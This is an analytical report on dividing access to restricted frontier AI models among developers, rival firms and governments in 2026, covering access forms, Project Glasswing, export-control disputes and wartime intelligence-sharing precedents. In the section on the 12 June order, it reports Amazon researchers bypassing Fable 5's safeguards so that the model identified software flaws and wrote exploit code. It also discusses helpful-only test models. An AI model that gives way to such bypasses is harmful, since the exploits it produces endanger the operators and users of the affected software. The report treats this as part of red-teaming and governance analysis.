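# Dividing Shared Access to AI Capabilities among Competing Developers and Their Governments

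## What is shared, who the parties are and what has to be decided

Shared access to an AI capability is an arrangement in which organisations that remain separate use something that only one or some of them hold, which may be a model, the computers that run it, or knowledge of how it behaves. The question of how to divide access arises mostly over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of developers (companies or projects that train such models) compete to build them. A government has legal authority over each developer, and other governments want to use models they cannot build. The question became a practical one in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic put new models into restricted release, open only to selected organisations.

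Shared access does not change who owns a capability. Under joint ownership, the parties hold title together, and each has a claim on the income and a say over any sale. Joint development means pooling money, machines or staff to build something, as states do for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. Public release has no defined set of parties, since anyone may take the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model independently. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, the US government can run those two models on isolated classified machines without dealing with OpenAI.

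In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis similarly distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Access is probably the easiest for a leading state to grant. It also leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier, and Clare and colleagues note that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage.

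### From test results to a copy of the weights

In 2024 a few researchers began to treat access as a separate governance question. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) split it into three choices: which groups get access, to which parts of the model (weights, code, training data, outputs), and in which style, for instance sampling answers, inspecting the weights or modifying them. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) called the resulting pattern an access regime. In its example, a company gives a safety institute the weights, lets trusted researchers train the model further through an interface, and gives the public only a chat window. These terms are still useful, but none of them covers the quantity of access, and they mostly describe one developer deciding about its own model. That was still a fair description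 two years later, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside access depended on the developer's discretion.

When rivals share access, much depends on whether the supplier can meter use (measure and cap it), monitor it (see what the user does) and revoke access.

| Form of access, weakest to strongest | Can the supplier meter it? | Can the supplier monitor it? | Can the supplier revoke it? | Does use deplete it? |
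|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Only by choosing what to send | No | No | No |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the computing behind it |
| Hosted access without safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not what the user has learned | Yes, the computing behind it |
| Fine-tuning on the supplier's servers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but not what the user has learned | Yes, the computing behind it |
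| Staff placed inside the developer | By headcount and time | Partly | The entry pass, not the knowledge | Only the hosts' time |
| Reserved computing capacity | Yes | The load; the content only if the supplier runs the machines | Yes, if the supplier runs the machines | Yes |
| Copy of the weights | No | No | No, unless the holder cooperates | No |

A recipient can learn from test results what a model can do without being able to use it. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the findings of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so even this limited form of sharing required giving the testers deeper access for a time. If a model's job is to find flaws in software, sharing a list of the flaws it found may give the recipient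 most of what they wanted from the model.

Under hosted access, the model runs on its owner's servers and the user sends queries. The controls are ordinary software. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a large company's staff and the models of several vendors, which controls who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. Permissions come in layers, and each layer can only narrow what the layers above it allow, with one exception for pilot groups. The head of a business unit can switch a model off for that unit but cannot override a lock set higher up. Developers and governments could copy nearly all of this, but the system depends on a single management above all the units, which they lack. For the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes access for vetted organisations and purposes only,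 with no public download. Users give up some privacy under hosted access. For example, a ministry that submits its defence software for inspection may be showing the host where that software is weak.

Safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters it places around the model. Testers often need them removed, because a model that refuses a task gives little evidence of whether it could do the task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access that OpenAI granted for testing GPT-5: the normal service, the service with filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. The outside testers included an American and a British government body and a team from Microsoft, and none had continuous access for longer than three weeks. The supplier can still count queries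 and close accounts, but without safeguards one dishonest user can do more harm before the supplier acts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. It also warns that if the interface returns the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, an outsider can work out the model's size and parts of its design.

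Fine-tuning is further training on examples the user picks. If it happens on the developer's servers, the altered model stays there and the developer can delete it. Kembery and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning interfaces as a reversible alternative to handing out weights. But someone who can retrain a model and probe its filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge is harder to take back.

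Placing staff inside a developer makes the problem harder, because people remember what they see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, sets out the terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, sends a team of six for four months. Depending on the assessment, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and may talk to the engineers; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material. A host can issue accounts that expire and log every file opened, but it can't control what visitors remember. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, and the talks covered minders from the lab's own staff and a ban on working at two labs at once. Those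 precautions are for independent assessors, whereas an engineer on loan from a competitor goes back to work for that competitor, and it is difficult to see what precaution would be enough.

Reserved computing capacity is a promised share of the machines, such as a number of processors or queries per hour. Unlike everything else in the table, it is valuable only because it is scarce, since a processor busy with one party's work cannot do another's. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos, a model under restricted release, from about 50 organisations to 120, partly for fear that the extra load would degrade the government's own use (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). A company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". Outsiders can hardly check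 either claim, because usually only the developer knows its own load. Any agreement on shares will have the same problem unless it lets the parties see the figures.

A party with its own copy of a model's weights can run the model with almost no involvement from the supplier. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), runs OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, and two other American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. In a passage of the article that van der Weij reproduced on the forum LessWrong, a scientist recalls that demand overwhelmed the new tool at once. Although the model does not wear out with use, the machine could serve only a limited number of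 people at a time.

OpenAI may well have attached contractual conditions to that copy, but it cannot shut it off remotely. Kembery and colleagues pointed out that nobody can retract or monitor public downloads. The same is true of a private copy, except that the supplier knows whom to ask. The supplier keeps some leverage because the copy stays at the version delivered while the supplier goes on to build better ones.

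Computing capacity runs out, but weights and methods do not. Sharing weights or methods still has a downside, because a training method that two companies know no longer gives either an edge over the other. The parties argue about how much capacity each one gets, but with a method they argue about whether to reveal it at all.

### Four parties with different aims

Four kinds of party recur. The developer holds the capability. A rival developer wants to use it and trains frontier models of its own. The home government has legal authority over the developer, and a partner government seeks access to something under another government's authority. One organisation can fill several of these roles. *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that Google, which trains its own Gemini models, was among the first recipients of Mythos. Some users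 don't fit neatly into these roles. NATO, for example, is an alliance of governments that includes the developer's own. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise.

Events in 2026 suggest that there are more than two sides, because a company and its government want different things. A developer earns money by serving customers at home and abroad, and wants a say in what they do with its product. Its government wants priority for its own agencies, wants to keep the capability from adversaries, and dislikes asking a company's permission. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down over how the military could use its models in classified settings, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the company's head should not have "sole decision-making over what we do".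 OpenAI gave way more readily. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI confined GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said in the same statement that it did not want this to become the long-term arrangement.

The home government is itself divided. Parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5, a model they had been using, because the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

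A developer can promise a partner government little, because a contract with the developer does not bind the developer's own government. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a US export order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and how users in allied countries lost them without warning or contractual remedy. Partner governments differ in what they ask for. In Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a European Commission spokesperson wants access to Mythos but rules out bargaining over EU law in return, while an Emirati minister wants trusted partners to help set the controls.

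### Admission, shares, control over use, exit

Any arrangement among these parties has to settle admission, shares, control over use, and exit. Admission covers who may join and in what form, and who decides on later applicants. Shares are the amounts of a limited capacity that each party receives, and the rule for allocating them. Control over use covers what a party may do with the capability, who can forbid a use, and who may pass the results on. Intelligence services handle that last point with originator control, under which the supplier decides. Exit covers how a party leaves, how the others can expel it, and what it keeps.

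The form of access determines how many of these decisions a developer can later change. A developer that hosts its model can revise all four at any time. Once it has delivered the weights, it cannot reverse admission, and it must rely on the recipient's promises about use and exit. The decisions also affect each other. A supplier that can cut a party off overnight hardly needs a formal veto over what that party does, because the threat serves as one.

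In an invented case, Alder, a developer in a country called Norland, has trained a model that finds flaws in software. Birch, its competitor in Westmark, has no model as good but has spare data centres. Norland's law lets its government forbid any foreign use of the model. Westmark is an ally of Norland and runs much of the same software in its hospitals and ministries. Together the companies can run 100 searches at once, 60 on Alder's machines and 40 on Birch's. Alder wants 30 for its own products, Birch wants 40, Norland's cyber agency wants 50 and Westmark's wants 30, a total of 150. A real model, Mythos, can find and exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that its users include infrastructure operators and the NSA.

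Alder has to decide whether to admit a competitor at all, and whether Birch gets finished lists of flaws, hosted access, or the weights. If Birch gets the weights, someone would have to load them onto its machines before those 40 searches could run. Does Westmark's government apply to Alder or to Norland, and who answers if a third country asks for access next year?

The parties have to decide how to divide the places, since they have requested 50 more than are available. They could divide them by contribution, need, payment or rank, and each rule favours a different party. Dividing by contribution would favour Birch, which supplies 40 places and asks for 40, while dividing by need might favour Westmark, which supplies none but may have the most exposed hospitals. The parties also need a rule for a week when an attack is under way and all of them want as much access as they can get.

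Control over use becomes difficult with the first serious discovery. Suppose a search by Birch finds a flaw in a mail server that both governments run. Birch wants to warn the manufacturer. Norland's intelligence service would rather keep the flaw secret and use it against an adversary. Westmark doesn't know about the flaw yet, and its ministries remain open to attack in the meantime. The parties have to decide whom Birch must tell and whether any of the others can stop Birch from disclosing the flaw.

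Then Norland orders Alder to stop serving foreigners. Someone has to decide how much notice Westmark gets, whether Birch takes its 40 places with it when it leaves, and what happens to the weights on Birch's machines and to the flaws the model has found but nobody has fixed.

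## Who gets access to restricted AI models in 2026 and who decides

Anthropic faced Alder's first choice, whether to admit a competitor, in spring 2026. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

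Google, as a rival developer, could learn something from working with Anthropic's model. But Anthropic had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Google, Apple and Microsoft make most of those, so a repair programme that excluded them would not have fixed much. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gave participants access to the model through their cloud services.

Anthropic published no quotas. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for its strongest model that June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Once the credits run out, a member's share depends largely on what it can pay, which favours a bank over a volunteer project. Anthropic offset this a little by donating $4 million to open-source security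 organisations.

Members had light duties, which were to share information and good practice with each other as far as they were able. Anthropic was to report publicly within 90 days. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work, but until then Anthropic would decide who could join.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. The first group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic allocates access by need, which it judges itself. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the test for admission as whether a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water,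 healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before it could start.

The White House had earlier opposed a smaller expansion, to 120 members. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before announcing the larger one, but did not say the government had agreed to it. The actual membership that month is also uncertain. In late June, Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put it at about 100, perhaps because some newcomers had not yet passed the security check.

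OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, but much less is public about its terms. According to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), both companies decided for themselves who got their most powerful models and often included major enterprise customers. A developer's list may therefore reflect both who most needs the model and who buys the most from the developer, and an outsider cannot easily tell why a given member was included. Neither company needed special legal power to draw up its list, because a supplier can ordinarily choose its customers.

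### What the June executive order provided

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the day Anthropic announced its expansion. Over the next six weeks, the power to choose recipients moved back and forth between the companies and the government.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations | Contract | No |
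| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more members | Contract | No |
| 2 June | The president orders agencies to design a framework for early access | Executive Order 14409 | Only for the agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Yes |
| 26 June | Commerce lets over 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 | Exemption from the licence requirement | Yes, for everyone not on the list |
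| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | None; a White House request | Formally no |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Withdrawal of the licence requirement | No longer |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the general release of GPT-5.6 | None | No |
| 14 July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Section 2(d) of the executive order | No |

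*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide this based on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government could select together.

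The order counts the 30 days back from when other trusted partners receive the model, which may be long before public release. The US government therefore gets access before every other privileged user, including the banks and software makers on a list like Glasswing's. Press accounts were unclear about this timing. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) described a review 30 days before release, without separating release to partners from release to the public.

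Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause, which the White House later relied on heavily, is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Under another clause, the order creates no enforceable right against the government, so an organisation left off a list of trusted partners could not sue under the order to be added.

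### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer as a result. Its other models remained available.

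The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A company that hosts a model can meter, monitor and revoke access as long as it knows who its users are, but mass-market products are more likely to collect payment details and email addresses than passports.

Anthropic says the trigger was a report from Amazon, a launch partner in Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

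Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different kind of reason in his letter. He acted because of the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

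Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and said every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstrated exploit. It also argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow bypass like this were enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute and through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

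Outsiders can check little of this. The tests that favour Anthropic are its own, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish its letter and, according to Anthropic, offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon earlier. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. These facts do not prove that the order was retaliation, but they make it harder to accept the stated reason as the full explanation, especially since a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

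The legal basis was weak in several places. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and they can stay private between the department and the company.

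Three objections came up within days. An essay for the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the regulation deals with military-intelligence users from specified countries, whereas the order covered nearly every foreigner, and that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The third objection, from members of Congress, was about procedure. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department lists a technology as emerging.

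The most important objection for shared access is that remote use of a model isn't an export. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, and a hosted model never leaves its owner's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move an unprecedented use of technology transfer laws to control the mere use of a model. If the experts are right, a developer's home government can stop it from sending weights abroad but needs a new law to stop it from answering foreign queries. If Lutnick is right, that government can already end any foreign customer's hosted access with one letter.

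ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hinders them. Taking a tool for fixing software away from defenders gives attackers more time to exploit flaws, unless the attackers were about to get the same tool.

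### Back in by government list

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after 12 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the export licence requirement on Mythos 5 for trusted companies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Companies not on the approved list still faced the licensing restrictions. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions qualified, including many Glasswing members and many Fortune 500 companies. Government agencies were among them, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

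The second letter relaxed the first letter's rule and changed its basis from a person's nationality to whether the government trusted their organisation. A foreign engineer at an approved American company could now use a model that her counterpart at an unapproved one could not. This rule is easier for a supplier to apply, since it knows its corporate customers even when it does not know their staff. It also meant that a government list replaced Anthropic's own. John Coleman of the free speech organisation Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objected that no one knew how the government had picked the companies. In CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, a Commerce spokesperson defended the two weeks of work as keeping America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", but this does not address Coleman's objection.

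Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days by Anthropic's dates. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses, show it threat reports before publication, and set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This allocation reserves a share of a scarce resource for the home government, though Anthropic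 did not state its size.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's own description, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given both sides a basis for their arguments on 12 June, when there was no published threshold for the government to act or for the company to resist.

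### OpenAI's customer-by-customer release

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were off. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

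A source told Axios that the government's reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published assessment was milder. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for exploiting them, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below "critical" in its own safety framework, but conceded that no benchmark captures every way someone might combine a model with other tools.

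The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. Accounts differ on whether the government could veto partners or was only notified of them. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Memos to employees tend to be more candid than public announcements, although this one became public through a leak to *The Information*. Altman's public complaint, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", also supports the memo's account.

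OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, as Fortune (2026) noted, and no one has pointed to a legal order. The company said it agreed because a limited preview was the quickest route to a general release, though it objected that such a process kept good tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. But it made that choice two weeks after the government had used export law to force its main competitor's best models off the market. Axios' source insisted that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before then. Even so, a company in that position has to consider what the government might do if it refuses.

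The request to OpenAI came from the White House, while the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, which left companies unsure who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, told CNN that the treatment of Fable 5 was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", though he accepted that government may recall a dangerous model.

OpenAI announced on 7 July that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest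 entirely with the companies".

### The argument over who picks the recipients

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which it described as a clearinghouse where open-source projects and companies that run critical infrastructure can quickly receive reports of software flaws and patch them (White House, 2026). The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with voluntary industry partners, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The executive order had asked for such a body to coordinate scanning, confirm reported flaws and prioritize repairs, but gave it no role in deciding who may use a model.

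Three days later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest frontier models. According to Income Magazine's summary, *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, one source said that under the new mechanism the White House would decide centrally which organisations may test or use them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, stated as fact that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed government approval. The White House again denied that it approves releases and described government testing as voluntary.

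Both accounts can be true, because the White House denied approving *releases* and CNBC's sources spoke about *recipients*. The executive order invites the government to help select trusted partners, so its involvement in the lists would not be surprising. If a developer will not include a partner the government objects to, the government has a veto, whether or not anyone calls it approval. But the claim that the White House dictates the lists rests on two unnamed sources, and Constantin's article repeats it without adding independent evidence. The documents support only the weaker claim that the government approved the Mythos 5 list by letter in June, at least saw the GPT-5.6 list, and had a standing invitation to help select later ones.

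Companies seeking access were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. When a developer picks its own members, companies can contact its sales department, but if the government says it does not control the list, they have no obvious place to apply and nowhere to appeal.

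Restricting access to a model offers protection only while the people excluded cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, so competition from abroad limited how long the restrictions could last. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it claimed came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, called that worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead by slowing itself down. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

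By October Anthropic was moving from picking users by hand towards taking applications. On 6 October it relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, all of which include its most capable models. Security teams can apply for the tier that fits their work, and existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic had written in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need advanced cyber tools, which is too many for a company or White House committee to select individually.

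### Partner governments at the back of the queue

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies. By Anthropic's description, it covered even the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both due at the G7 summit in Evian, France, while the models were off. America's G7 allies were refused access.

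Foreign organisations then waited longer than American ones. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the export controls ended, Mythos 5 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said that it was still coordinating with the government on its international partners. It was therefore withholding Mythos 5 from customers in allied countries until the government consented, although the White House said a week later that no consent was needed.

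Executive Order 14409 has no category for allied governments. It covers federal agencies, state and local authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and "trusted partners", so an ally can get access only as a trusted partner, alongside banks and software firms, and only after the US government. The dispute over the British institute followed that sequence. In September the United States asked that new models be kept from the institute until US testing was complete, and the request was reversed in October.

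One argument for the request is that the home government may want to know what a model can do before any foreign government does, even a close ally. Another is that giving fewer parties early access reduces the chance of a leak. But pre-release tests are useful while the developer still has time to change something, and a second tester who has to wait for the first to finish may have no time left before release. The British government, which relies on its own institute's findings, would also have to rely on what Washington tells it until that institute could test the model.

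ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also gained access in September. Tucker reported that OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI in November. Both bodies serve many governments, so how much each member benefits depends on whether they may share what they find using the models. For example, Portuguese hospitals would not benefit if ENISA found a flaw in their software but could not report it to Portugal's government.

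None of these grants created a rule for the next applicant. One possible rule is the proposed priority access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members already have procedures for handling each other's secrets, which makes them the easiest allies to admit safely. But the allies that are easiest to admit are not the only ones that need access. No EU state belongs to the Five Eyes, yet European ministries and power companies run much of the same software, and an attacker who gets in through a European supplier can then reach its American customers.

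A partner government that cannot get a model might try to run or train its own, and for that it needs chips. In November 2026 a US rule on remote access to chips raised the same question about computing power that Lutnick's first letter had raised about models, namely whether using something remotely counts as receiving it. A company abroad can rent processors over a network without any chip crossing a border, just as it can query Mythos without holding the weights. If remote use counts as receiving, the home government's authority extends to foreign customers of every data centre under its law. An ally shut out of a restricted model could then need the same government's permission to use the computers it had hoped to use instead.

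## How intelligence allies pass on access and keep control

The Five Eyes countries, which may get priority access to restricted models, have shared secret material with each other since the Second World War. They do this through liaison, a standing exchange between organisations that stay separate and answer to their own superiors. They exchange products such as decoded messages, methods such as the solution to a cipher, and staff, who work in each other's offices. Either side can ask the other to take on a task but can't order it to. Because nobody has authority over both to settle a dispute, they have to agree beforehand on what each will share routinely, what it may hold back and whom else it may tell.

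Most public information about these terms concerns signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of other countries' communications. Britain and the United States worked out the terms in three agreements between 1942 and 1946 and have since declassified much of the text.

### Dividing the targets

Britain proposed such an exchange to the American naval attaché in London in June 1940, when France had fallen and the United States was still neutral. The first far-reaching agreement, the Holden Agreement, covered only the two countries' navies. They signed it on 2 October 1942, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2023). The US Navy took overall responsibility for Japanese naval codes, although Britain continued to take part.

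Britain gave up some of its own codebreaking capacity in return. Under the terms in *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942), it would stop breaking naval codes at Kilindini, its station on the Kenyan coast, and keep only a unit that read messages using solutions from elsewhere. That unit had to pass on any further pieces of a code it worked out. Britain would also disband a joint unit with the Australians. The agreement barred Eric Nave, a codebreaker, from serving at the naval station in Melbourne, whose American commander thought Nave had breached security by wanting to share information with the army's codebreakers.

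The American army took longer than the navy to reach terms with the British. *British-U.S. Navy COMINT Agreements of 1943–44*, a chapter in a history of American wartime codebreaking, explains that the navy could settle policy within a single organisation and had worked with the British before the war. The army reached its agreement, known as BRUSA, on 17 May 1943 with the Government Code and Cypher School, the codebreaking service at Bletchley Park.

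BRUSA covered the signals of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The War Department took main responsibility for reading Japanese military and air codes, and the British took the German and Italian ones (War Department, 1943). Each side promised to share everything it learned about detecting, intercepting and solving these signals. The agreement left out diplomatic and neutral traffic, which the two sides put off until later talks.

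German machine ciphers, such as Enigma, got special treatment. Both sides thought it impracticable to duplicate the British work, because it needed so many people and each additional person who knew about it added to the risk of a leak. The Americans therefore received the results and a place in the work, without building a second centre:

- American liaison officers at Bletchley could see all decoded material and chose what to send to Washington.
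- An American party in Britain solved keys on British machines, under a shared plan to avoid duplication.
- Researchers in Washington looked for new methods of attack, with British help.
- The head of the British service had the final decision on security and on what went to commanders in the field.

BRUSA also barred Americans who did solution work in Britain from transferring elsewhere except for very urgent reasons, which limited where they could take what they had learned.

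The Americans also accepted the existing British security rules, which limited what a commander could do with the intelligence. Recipients had to burn messages from high-grade ciphers (known as Ultra) once they had acted on them. A commander who learned the position of an enemy ship this way could not attack it until reconnaissance had gone out, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. The rules were strict because a careless attack in one theatre could make the enemy change its ciphers, and then every theatre would lose the source.

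### Exchange by default

The third agreement, signed on 5 March 1946 and later known as UKUSA, replaced the wartime agreements and covered all foreign communications. The draft in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), which representatives of both sides approved on 1 November 1945, lists six kinds of product to exchange, from raw intercepts to translations. The detailed rules in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) came a week before the signing, and together with the agreement they made sharing the default.

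| Material | What each side owed the other | How it could hold something back |
|---|---|---|
| Raw intercepts | Copies of everything, promptly and without request | Only with the other side's agreement |
| Finished intelligence | Everything, without request | Only with the other side's agreement |
| Methods and techniques | Everything | By notice, with a description; no agreement needed |
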